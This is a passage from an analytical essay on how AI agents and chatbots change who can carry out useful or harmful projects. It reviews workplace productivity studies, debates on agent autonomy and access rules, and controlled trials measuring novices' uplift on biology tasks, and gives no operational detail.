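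The same formula applies to useful projects. If 100,000 people want something like the choir's website and the other factors change in the same way, the expected number of finished projects rises from 200 to 20,000. There are still a hundred useful successes for every harmful one. Because both grow by the same factor, the net effect becomes a hundred times larger but can't switch between benefit and harm. It is a benefit if a hundred websites do more good than one harmful success does damage, and a harm if they do less.

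In reality the factors affect each other. For example, people who can attempt an attack only with an agent's help may be less competent than those who could already try, which would lower the average chance of success. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimated a similar product for nine kinds of cyberattack: the number of attackers, the attacks each makes in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage it does. It estimated that the AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage for seven of the nine. The factor that contributed most varied between kinds of attack, but it was never the number of attempts, because more attempts also bring a greater risk of detection and need more infrastructure. The tenfold rise in attempts in the invented example may therefore be too high.

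These estimates are rough. Most come from language models simulating experts. Human experts also assessed one of the scenarios, and they expected a much larger increase in risk than the models did, in places more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

### What can separate the two sides

Unlike a useful project, a harmful one usually has a victim who resists. Banks try hard to stop fraud, for example, while nobody tries to stop the choir from getting its website. A good defence therefore makes misuse less likely to succeed without affecting most useful projects. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate that people would see 300 times as many spam emails if companies didn't invest in filtering. Defenders can also use the same agents to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. Some weapons are hard to defend against once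 somebody has them, and for those Anderljung and Hazell favour restricting access earlier.

Access rules reduce the share of people who are able to carry out a harmful project, but they almost always block some useful projects too. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They judge a restriction by two ratios: the total harm of the misuses compared with the total value of the uses, and how strongly the restriction affects misuse compared with use. Suppose an identity check prevents 90% of the 200 harmful successes above and 5% of the 20,000 useful ones. Even this well-aimed rule stops more useful projects (1,000) than crimes (180), because useful projects are so much more common. It is worth having only if a crime does at least 5.6 times as much harm as a useful project does good. Serious crimes easily meet that threshold, but petty ones may not.

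Timing also matters, because defenders who get a new model first can repair weaknesses before attackers find them. But legitimate users have reasons to be slow. A hospital is sensible to hold back because it has to deal with the agent's mistakes, whereas a criminal may not care what else breaks. Anthropic sampled actions by agents built on its models and estimated that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions, and that 73% had a person involved in some way, though it thinks its method overestimates human involvement. It also concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them.

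Criminals can often tolerate failure better, too. Under the constant-rate model, an agent with a half-life of one hour reaches 99% reliability only on tasks of less than a minute, but it completes tasks of a little over three hours about 10% of the time. Someone who can try twenty targets and needs only one success can therefore delegate much more to it than someone who needs to be right every time. This doesn't always favour misuse, since researchers can also discard nineteen bad ideas to get one good one, and an attacker whose first failure alerts the police gets no second try. But for crimes that are easy to repeat, agents may become useful to criminals before they are reliable enough for many honest jobs.

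### Whether to build fully autonomous agents

One response is to stop short of full autonomy. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints. The paper examines how more autonomy affects fourteen values, such as privacy, safety and efficiency. It concludes that the more control a person gives up, the greater the risks to people, and it finds no clear benefit of full autonomy. It cites a 1980 incident in which American warning systems falsely reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles, and people discovered the mistake by checking one system against another.

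Mitchell and colleagues find that some benefits grow with autonomy, including efficiency and help for people who need assistance, but they argue that semi-autonomous agents offer a better balance of benefit and risk. That is plausible for accidents, because a person who checks the work halfway can catch an error before it ruins the rest. It is much less convincing for deliberate misuse, which their paper hardly discusses. Keeping a person in control protects the public only if that person means well, as the officer checking the warnings in the missile story did.

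Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, and would leave that decision to developers. They propose that an independent body test agents and issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level of autonomy at which each operates. Anthropic's data partly support the distinction between autonomy and capability. The longest stretches of unsupervised work by its coding agent grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth, whereas one would expect jumps at each new model if capability alone determined it. But Anthropic also found that autonomy in practice depends on the model, the product and the user, so developers only partly control it.

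Feng and colleagues concede that an agent that needs a person's approval to earn money poses similar risks to one that earns it by itself, if approval takes only a simple yes, because a criminal will give it. Approval steps still take time. If an attempt needs 100 approvals at ten seconds each, twenty attempts take more than five hours of clicking. A low autonomy level can therefore reduce the number of attempts at misuse, though it slows legitimate users as well. An autonomy certificate also does little to stop someone who runs an open-weight model in their own agent software.

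### Ability without training

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, worries more about who the new users are. For most of history, people needed skill to do difficult things. Computers changed that. "Script kiddies", for example, were amateurs who attacked computers with tools that others had written. AI is widening the gap between skill and ability much faster, as agents let people do difficult things without the training. Schneier argues that long training also gives people a moral code, which is why murderous doctors and engineers are rare even though any doctor knows how to poison someone and any bridge engineer knows where to put the explosives.

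In terms of the formula, this claim means that people who were able to do harm used to be less likely to want to. Readers of Schneier's blog suggested that people who want to do harm rarely have the patience for ten years of medical school, and that teachers fail some of those who do. Whether the cause was this or ethics lessons, the training kept many dangerous people out, and an agent lets them skip it.

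Schneier doubts that safeguards can replace this filter for long, because people will share open models without them, and because nobody can teach a model to repair software without also teaching it what attackers need to know. The first argument relies on his claim that small open models are already as good as the leading ones. If they are instead some months behind, safeguards on the leading models would delay misuse by about that long, which is roughly what Schneier concedes. He recommends using AI to strengthen defences.

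One reader objected that the problem is scale rather than skill, because a compromised computer is dangerous when attackers can combine it with thousands of others, whoever wrote the code. This is partly a dispute about which factor has grown more. In the invented example, skill and scale each contributed a factor of ten, and the estimates by Murray and colleagues don't single out either. Scale without skill is an old problem, though, and Schneier's point about restraint applies only to newcomers.

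A huge increase in unskilled attackers matters even if they all use the same method. Another reader argued that it makes no difference, because a defence that stops one of them stops them all. With a shared method, the 2,000 attempts in the invented example would succeed or fail together. If there were a 10% chance that the weakness they relied on was still open, there would be a 90% chance of no successes and a 10% chance of 2,000. The expected number of successes would still be 200, but they would come all at once in a rare disaster instead of steadily. Agents that adapt to each target would make the attempts less alike, so a single defence would be less effective against them.

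### Novices or experts

People who worry about weapons disagree about whether helping novices or helping experts is more dangerous. The main argument that helping novices is more dangerous is that there are far more of them. Suppose that one person in a million would commit mass murder if they could. A country of 100 million people would have 100 such people, but its 100,000 trained biologists would include only 0.1 on average. If AI raised the biologists' chance of success from 10% to 50%, it would add 0.04 expected attacks. Raising everyone else's chance from zero to 0.1% would add 0.1.

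The argument for experts starts from past attacks, which suggest that trained people are willing to attack more often than the simple calculation assumes. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in science, and the FBI concluded that a senior researcher at an American army laboratory had sent the anthrax letters of 2001. But the record would look the same if many novices wanted to attack and the skill barrier stopped them. In that case, it is weak evidence of who would attack if the barrier were lower.

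Experts also tend to benefit earlier, because they know what to ask and can tell when an answer is wrong. People with some training may have useful help long before complete beginners can succeed. The chain model suggests that this middle group gains the most. Someone with a 95% chance of completing each of nine steps and a 5% chance of completing the tenth finishes 3% of the time. If AI raises the chance at the tenth step to 50%, they finish 32% of the time. A novice with a 50% chance at each of the other nine steps also improves tenfold, but only from about 0.01% to 0.1%. An AI model that helped equally with every step would favour the novice more.

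In computer crime, Murray and colleagues found no consistent pattern favouring weak or strong attackers, although the largest increase in risk came from amateurs sending fraudulent emails. Schneier thinks AI systems are still more effective when skilled attackers use them. Novices and experts probably gain in different ways. An agent lets a novice attempt an attack, while a skilled hacker, who could already do that, mainly gains time to make many more attempts. A trial that gives everyone one task and counts how many finish it would miss most of the skilled hacker's gain.

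## Evidence from legitimate use: who gains and how much

Researchers can compare how much AI helps novices and experts much more easily in ordinary jobs than in crime, because employers let them watch and a single company may have thousands of workers. In these jobs, novices usually gain most when the task is well defined. The results are more mixed when people have to judge whether the AI is right.

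### Beginners in ordinary jobs

The best-known result comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which followed 5,172 customer-support workers at a business-software company as the company introduced, in stages, an assistant that suggested replies to customers. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The less skilled and less experienced resolved about 30% more, while the best workers became slightly faster but did slightly lower-quality work. Workers with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as those with more than six months' experience without it.

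The assistant had learned from the conversations of the company's successful workers, and the weaker workers began to write more like the stronger ones. This bears on the argument over tacit knowledge, because the model picked up habits from examples without anyone writing them down as rules. The result supports Brent and McKelvey's view for know-how that shows up in text, but it provides little evidence about know-how that depends on hands and eyes.

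Later experiments mostly confirm the pattern. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial from early 2024 with 5,940 customer-service workers at Alibaba, all in their first year. Access to an assistant cut the time needed to identify a customer's problem by 7.9% and slightly raised customers' ratings. Workers used its suggestions in only about a fifth of chats, and the estimated effect of using them was about four times as large as the effect of access. The weakest workers gained most. The top fifth got worse ratings, and more of their customers came back with the same problem, possibly because the assistant disrupted the way they handled several chats at once. Across all workers, the share of customers who came back didn't change, so the assistant didn't lead to more problems being solved.

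*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,174 Argentine adults with different amounts of schooling. Participants were given an email from an imaginary boss and had to work out what was going wrong in a business and propose a solution. Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.55 standard deviations higher. With AI, both groups did much better and the gap shrank to 0.14, about a quarter of its original size. The remaining gap apparently arose because the more educated participants used the tool somewhat better, for example by giving it more detail.

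These people faced a lower skill barrier than the choir secretary. The support workers already had the job, and the Argentine participants could all attempt the email. Doing a familiar job 30% faster is different from doing a job that was previously impossible. (Experiments on hacking tasks have estimated larger gains for novices.)

### When experts gain more

Other studies, by contrast, found that AI helped mainly people who were already successful or experienced. Cruces and colleagues describe a field experiment in which Kenyan entrepreneurs received business advice from an AI. The advice had no clear effect on average profits, but businesses that were already doing well improved and struggling ones got worse. In data on more than 160,000 software developers, the gains went mainly to experienced developers, with little sign of a benefit for those early in their careers.

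*Verified, not generated* (2026) offers a plausible explanation: weaker users catch up when the AI supplies expertise they lack or when its output is reliably good. They fall behind, or do worse than they would without AI, when they have to decide which of its suggestions to accept. The support assistant passed on methods that had worked for the same company, while the entrepreneurs got open-ended advice and had to choose what to follow. Both effects have appeared among consultants. AI helped the weaker ones most on tasks within the model's ability, but on a task beyond it, consultants with AI were less likely to reach the right answer than those without.

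*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) similarly concludes that less skilled users gain most on well-defined tasks, while more skilled users tend to gain more on complex, open-ended ones. Skill in using AI may also matter. In a randomised experiment on studying a technical subject, Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, found that neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who gained, but the ability to get useful answers from the model, filter them and check them did. People who were bad at this gained little or did worse.

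A novice attempting a crime is probably more like the Kenyan entrepreneur than the support worker, because no employer has tested the advice first. This is a reason to expect AI to help the novice less than the support study suggests. That reason weakens as models improve, because users can simply trust the output on more tasks.

### Trials with experienced developers

METR (2026) has run two trials with experienced open-source developers. In each trial, the developers picked tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. In the first trial, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

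The second trial began in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, tasks took the original developers 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out zero effect.

METR thinks the second trial probably understates the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without.

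A trial can understate the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts eight of them to nine hours each and the other two to two hours each, which saves 24% of the total time. If the developer keeps those two out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10%.

So the slowdown finding applies to the tools of early 2025. METR believes that more recent models speed up developers meaningfully, but it can't tell from its trials by how much.

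Other workplace results are also modest. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) pooled 23 studies of programming and found an average productivity gain of 0.33 standard deviations (interval 0.09 to 0.58). The gains tended to be smaller in companies and open-source projects than in controlled experiments. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) reports two days of industry tests in which an agent didn't help developers finish more tasks or finish them faster. The developers' inexperience with agents was a major reason, so practice might change the result.

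### Finishing a task without learning it

Someone who finishes a task with AI may be no better at it afterwards. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks using a software library (a package of ready-made code) that none of them had used before. Half had a chat assistant that could write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz about the library without using AI.

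The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, and the gap was widest on questions about finding errors. They weren't significantly faster either, largely because some of them spent up to 11 of the 35 minutes allowed writing questions to the assistant. All 26 people with AI completed the second task, compared with 22 of the 26 without it, a difference small enough to be chance.

The results varied a lot with how people used the assistant:

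| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then let it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
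| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the table can't show that the approach caused the score. But the programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which is good practice at finding errors and a sensible explanation for the difference in scores. People can finish a task with help at each step and still be unable to do it alone next time.

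This difference matters for repeated misuse because an account ban could stop someone who still needs the AI for the next attempt, while someone who has learned the skill could carry on.

In some studies, people keep some of the benefit after they lose access to the AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that when the support assistant broke down, workers were still more productive than before they had it, especially those who had followed its suggestions closely. They had been handling the same kinds of problem for months, which is much better practice than one short session. Cruces and colleagues also tested people without AI straight after the email task. The less educated participants who had used AI did slightly better than those who hadn't. Heavy users did well on the email regardless of how much effort they made themselves, but only those who had made much effort did substantially better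 on the follow-up.

### Delegation in practice

*Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) points out that the main productivity studies tested tools that complete a line of code or answer questions. They are therefore mostly evidence about step-by-step assistance. The largest body of evidence on delegation is records of what people do with agents.

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy shows that most delegation is brief. The company's coding agent typically works for about 45 seconds before it stops, and stretches of 45 minutes are extreme cases. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions Anthropic sampled from its business customers, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, perhaps because approving every step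 of a long task is impractical.

In the same study, people interrupted the coding agent most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of cases), which a novice often can't do. The agent also stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and a novice would struggle to answer some of those questions.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) looked directly at what users contributed to about 400,000 sessions with the coding agent between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. An AI model read each session and rated how well the user understood the task, which is separate from being able to program. An accountant who has never written code but knows exactly which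 rules a bookkeeping program must enforce counts as an expert at that task.

Sessions with novices ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or above. Verified success means there was firm evidence of success, such as passing tests. When something went wrong, novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Occupation mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%.

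If this is right, agents have mostly removed the need to know how to program, but have done much less to reduce the need to understand the problem. A fraudster who knows how banks work but can't write code would gain more from an agent than a complete beginner would.

One weakness of this evidence is that the ratings of expertise and success came from the same transcripts. A user who gives precise instructions and asks for tests will look more expert and also leave more evidence of success. When partial success is counted, the gap is smaller, with rates of 77% for novices and 91% to 92% for users rated intermediate or above. The study also compares different people who chose their own tasks, so it can't measure uplift even after adjusting for the type of work.

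### Hours saved, according to the people saving them

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They put most of that time back into research. But about 44% said that their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. This fits the chain model, which predicts that the limiting step will be work that somebody has to do by hand.

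Checking the AI's output uses up some of the saved time. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall quotes Codreanu as saying that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it on checking. For somebody who saves seven hours, that is more than an hour and three quarters. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found in *Science at the Frontier* that the 1,819 scientists whose usage records they studied asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its work after about a third of requests, and more often when the request needed greater expertise.

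People are bad at estimating how much time AI saves them, because they have to imagine doing the same work without it. The developers in the first METR trial overestimated AI's effect by 40 percentage points on average. METR (2026) later surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much it increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. The gain in speed is larger than the gain in value when people use AI for jobs that weren't worth doing before. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could examine the published work of two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating.

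Survey results also depend on who answers. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part in its survey, and Codreanu and colleagues recruited through online panels, where frequent AI users may be more common. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a much broader survey of 38,375 American adults, gives a less favorable picture. It found that 55% of workers don't use AI regularly, and that the 9% who save at least eight hours a week account for more than half of all hours saved. Savings rise steeply with education and seniority.

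The survey and the support study measure different things, so their seemingly opposite results can both be true. An experiment gives beginners and experts the same tool for the same task, while a survey also reflects who has a job where AI is useful and who chooses to use it. A beginner could gain more than an expert from each use and still save fewer hours a week.

Surveys of time saved also don't measure the gain that matters most for the skill barrier, which is being able to do a task one couldn't have done at all before. The choir secretary, for example, can't say how long the website would have taken without AI, because the secretary couldn't have built it.

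### Finding flaws before attackers do

DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran a two-year competition, the AI Cyber Challenge, to see how far AI can help defenders. The competing systems had to find and repair software flaws without human help. DARPA reported that in the final, in August 2025, they found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers hadn't planted, and produced repairs for 11 of them.

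Finding a flaw first helps defenders only if the fix reaches most computers before attackers learn to exploit the flaw, and publishing a fix shows attackers where to look. This is one reason developers have sometimes given their strongest security models to selected defenders first.

Specialist teams built the systems in DARPA's competition, so the results aren't evidence that novices can defend software with AI. But repairs also benefit people with no technical skill. If someone fixes a flaw in software that a choir's website uses, the site becomes safer as soon as the hosting company installs the fix, even if the choir's secretary never knew about the flaw.

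## Experiments with novices on biology tasks

Researchers have so far used three safe substitutes for dangerous biology work: writing plans, answering sets of difficult questions, and doing laboratory work with harmless materials. How much AI seems to help novices depends a lot on which substitute researchers use.

### The early planning studies

The first controlled studies asked people to write plans. In 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had 15 small teams plan a biological attack on paper, some using only the internet and others also using a language model. The teams with a model did no better. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which tabulates human studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, gives a p-value of 0.64 for the difference, meaning that if AI had no effect, chance would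 produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time.

In the same year, OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic's 2024 trial with 30 experts found no significant uplift either.

These studies were small and could easily have missed a moderate effect. RAND's teams also used models that sometimes refused to help, so their results partly reflected those refusals. Still, it was reasonable to conclude in 2024 that a chatbot added little to a search engine for this kind of planning.

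Then the models improved. The British government's AI Security Institute reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models overtook biologists with doctorates on its open-ended questions in early 2024 and first wrote feasible laboratory protocols late that year. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. In Anthropic's 2025 planning trial, the uplift ratio was 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.

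A post on METR's website, by one of the people who ran the largest laboratory trial, explains why this was awkward for developers. They had been able to cite low scores on biology tests as evidence that their models lacked the knowledge to be dangerous. Once the models outscored experts, the tests could no longer rule out the danger, but they didn't show that a novice could use the models' knowledge.

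### Difficult questions at a computer

Zhang and colleagues gave their 57 novices eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. The ten without a scientific background worked through the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. Most of the other 47 did a single long task, with AI access assigned at random.

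The main result, the 4.16-fold improvement, is an odds ratio, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 20% chance, for example, means odds of one to four. After statistical adjustment, Zhang and colleagues put accuracy at about 5% with the internet alone and a little over 17% with AI, so accuracy was about three and a half times as high with AI. That is still a big improvement, but novices with AI got more than four-fifths of the answers wrong.

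The questions were hard for experts too. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 5% with the internet and 28% with AI, while experts scored 22%. On a test about human pathogens, the corresponding scores were 10%, 41% and 31%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. On the fourth, molecular biology, they scored 25% and the experts scored 33%. The comparison probably favors the novices, because they had plenty of time and the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

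Models working alone often beat the novices using them. On the molecular biology test, one model scored 49%, nearly twice as much as the novices with AI. The main exception was a very hard general exam, on which novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. A few participants had found that exam's questions online, so this isn't strong evidence that people added anything. About 83% of the novices with AI tried to check what the models told them. Checking is normally sensible, but people who can't judge an answer will reject some correct ones, and in this study the novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

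AI gave no advantage on one of the eight task sets. It was a long design exercise in virology, and novices scored 58% without AI and 53% with it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this was because they had given every participant the most important scientific paper on the subject. If so, a good part of the help on other tasks may have consisted of finding the right source. (They had also left out part of the instructions by accident, and the models refused some requests, so the result is hard to interpret.)

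AI also seems to have helped people notice mistakes. An automated analysis found that the share of responses containing corrections of major errors was 37 percentage points higher with AI, though the interval runs from 6 to 67. Yet only 12% of participants named finding errors as the most useful kind of help, while most preferred explanations or information.

The novices were overconfident even with this help. When they said they were completely certain, they were correct about 45% of the time with AI and 35% without it.

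Only ten people supplied the results for six of the eight task sets, so one or two unusual participants could have strongly influenced them. Participants also knew whether they had access to AI, which may have affected how hard they tried.

The AI Security Institute found a similar effect on written instructions for laboratory work. People without a scientific background had 4.7 times the odds (interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible protocol for a virology procedure if they could use AI as well as the internet. "Feasible" meant that no essential component was missing, and the institute tried out some protocols in a laboratory to check its scoring. The odds ratio alone doesn't show how many people succeeded, because a rise from 5% to 20% and a rise from 50% to 82% both give about 4.7 but would have quite different implications.

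### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues, most of them at the research nonprofit Active Site, ran the largest trial of physical laboratory work. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions. Half had internet access, and the other half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology.

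All participants received safety training and a four-hour lesson in using AI. They then worked on their own. Nobody showed them how the equipment worked, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

Three of the five tasks formed a "core sequence" that stands in for the main stages of making a virus from its genetic code. The virus in the trial was harmless and simpler to make than some that cause disease.

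| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Keeping human cells alive (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling pieces of DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring genetic material | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The last row shows the main outcome, which the researchers had chosen in advance. It represents five of the 76 people with the internet and four of the 77 with AI. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant, although the one for keeping cells alive comes close. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI and 63% of those without kept cells alive, which is a significant difference. AI users also finished that task about six days sooner.

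Hong and colleagues then divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. At 21 of those steps, the completion rate was higher in the AI group. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reached the sixth step of a task had already done the first five, so an early lead shows up again at every later step. In a statistical model based on how far each person got, the probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, which is fairly good evidence that AI got people further.

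To better estimate the effect on finishing, the researchers pooled all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of completing a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have slightly lowered the success rate or doubled it, but it almost certainly didn't quadruple it. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves a bit less weight than one planned in advance.

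The trial turned out to be too small to answer its main question. The expected completion rates for the core sequence were 19% in the internet group and 40% in the AI group, but only about 6% of participants finished. At that rate, the trial had roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. The lack of a significant difference is therefore good evidence against a huge effect but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

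Smaller laboratory studies add little to this. In the Los Alamos pilot, three of the five people with ChatGPT finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If ChatGPT made no difference to who finished, a split at least this favourable to it would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four of the five people with ChatGPT had finished. The paper reports three of five for the other group, but its own counts add up to two. Anthropic ran an eight-person laboratory study in 2025 and found no evidence of uplift.

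*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues that such studies should record in detail where each person gets stuck rather than aim for statistical significance, because people and laboratories vary too much. The larger trial excluded a fourfold effect, which close observation of ten people could not have done. But detailed records are useful too, since much of what Hong and colleagues learned about why AI didn't help more came from reading participants' conversations with it.

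### Why novices gained more at the computer

The two experiments ran at around the same time and used many of the same models, so the choice of models can't explain much of the difference between a 3.5-fold gain and a 1.4-fold gain. The results are somewhat closer than those figures suggest. At the bottom of Zhang and colleagues' interval, an odds ratio of 2.63, accuracy would rise from 5% to about 12%, a 2.4-fold gain, while the interval for the laboratory tasks extends to 2.62. But the difference is probably real, and it has several plausible causes.

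The most straightforward explanation is that the experiments counted different things. Answering a question takes one right answer, while completing the core sequence takes success on three tasks with several steps each. As the chain model predicts, a single difficult task can hide progress on the others. In this trial, the difficult task was probably the DNA task, which fewer than one in five people in either group completed.

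The trial's figures don't fit the simple version of that model, which treats the tasks as independent. Participants had to succeed with the cells before they could attempt the virus, so the share who managed both is the share who produced the virus, 12% with the internet and 18% with AI. Multiplying by the success rates on the DNA task predicts that 2.2% of the internet group and 2.9% of the AI group would complete all three tasks. The actual rate was about three times as high for the internet group and nearly twice as high for the AI group, so the same able or persistent people tended to succeed at all three.

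About nine people in the internet group produced the virus, and five of them completed the whole sequence. In the AI group, about 14 produced it and four completed the sequence. AI may have helped some weaker participants through the cell and virus tasks but not the DNA task. With so few people, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Tacit knowledge is another likely cause, and some of the evidence is consistent with this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video can show what to do with your hands. During the trial, AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

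But the results for individual tasks aren't what the tacit-knowledge argument predicts. Keeping cells alive requires sterile technique and the ability to recognize healthy cells, which people usually learn from a mentor. More than half of the internet group succeeded without one, and AI seemed to help most on this task. AI made no visible difference on the DNA task because the models often gave wrong answers, even though that task involved more analysis and planning at a computer, which chatbots should be best at. AI users first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but they were no more likely to request the right ones.

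This is evidence against the expectation that AI would help more with planning than with bench work. It also counts against the stronger claims about tacit knowledge, at least for skills at this level. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley could fairly reply that her argument concerns whole weapons programmes, in which people have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials and fit the stages together. The trial supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately. The results don't vindicate Brent and McKelvey either. After eight weeks with some of the world's best models, 31% of the AI group hadn't kept their cells alive to the required standard, and more than 80% had failed each of the harder tasks.

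*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two experiments, concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. This is right on average, but the DNA task shows that novices can also get stuck on digital work if the model is wrong and they can't tell.

Heavier users of the models did not clearly do better in the laboratory trial, though poor use may also have contributed to the low success rates. Use ranged from almost nothing to very heavy, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture. On the cell task, the odds ratio for heavier use was 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, and sharing pictures made no difference.

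The AI Security Institute reports the opposite from its internal laboratory studies, in which novices succeeded at hard tasks with AI and those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. Its report gives no figures for these studies. Such correlations are hard to interpret. People who are stuck ask more questions, which would make AI look useless, but so do people who are keen and careful, which would make it look helpful. Separating these effects would require a trial that randomly assigns some participants to much better training in using AI.

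### What the experts expected

Expert forecasts about AI and biology have been wrong in both directions. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reported the views of 46 experts and 22 general forecasters with strong records. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most of them didn't expect AI to do that before 2030. Tests by the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio showed that o3 had matched such a team on the test by April 2025.

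The same institute later asked people to predict the result of the laboratory trial before anyone had seen it. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compare the answers of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. (A wet lab is a laboratory for physical experiments.)

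| Who | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Everyone (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists did worst, even though they knew the work best. They may have forgotten how hard it is for a beginner, much like the former weapons scientists whom Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed. But the groups were small, so the differences between them could be partly due to chance.

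So experts were too slow to expect that AI would pass a difficult test and too quick to expect that it would help novices in a laboratory. Together these mistakes undermine the jump from 0.3% to 1.5%, because it relied on a test score as a sign of practical help. The second panel apparently didn't believe in the jump anyway. Its median forecast for 2028 was 0.3%, even though AI had already matched the virologists. (The panels contained different mixtures of people, and the second question also covered outbreaks that cause a trillion dollars of damage.)

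After forecasters learned the result, their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 people who answered both surveys, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. A small change seems about right, because the trial could rule out only a large effect and covered only models from one summer.

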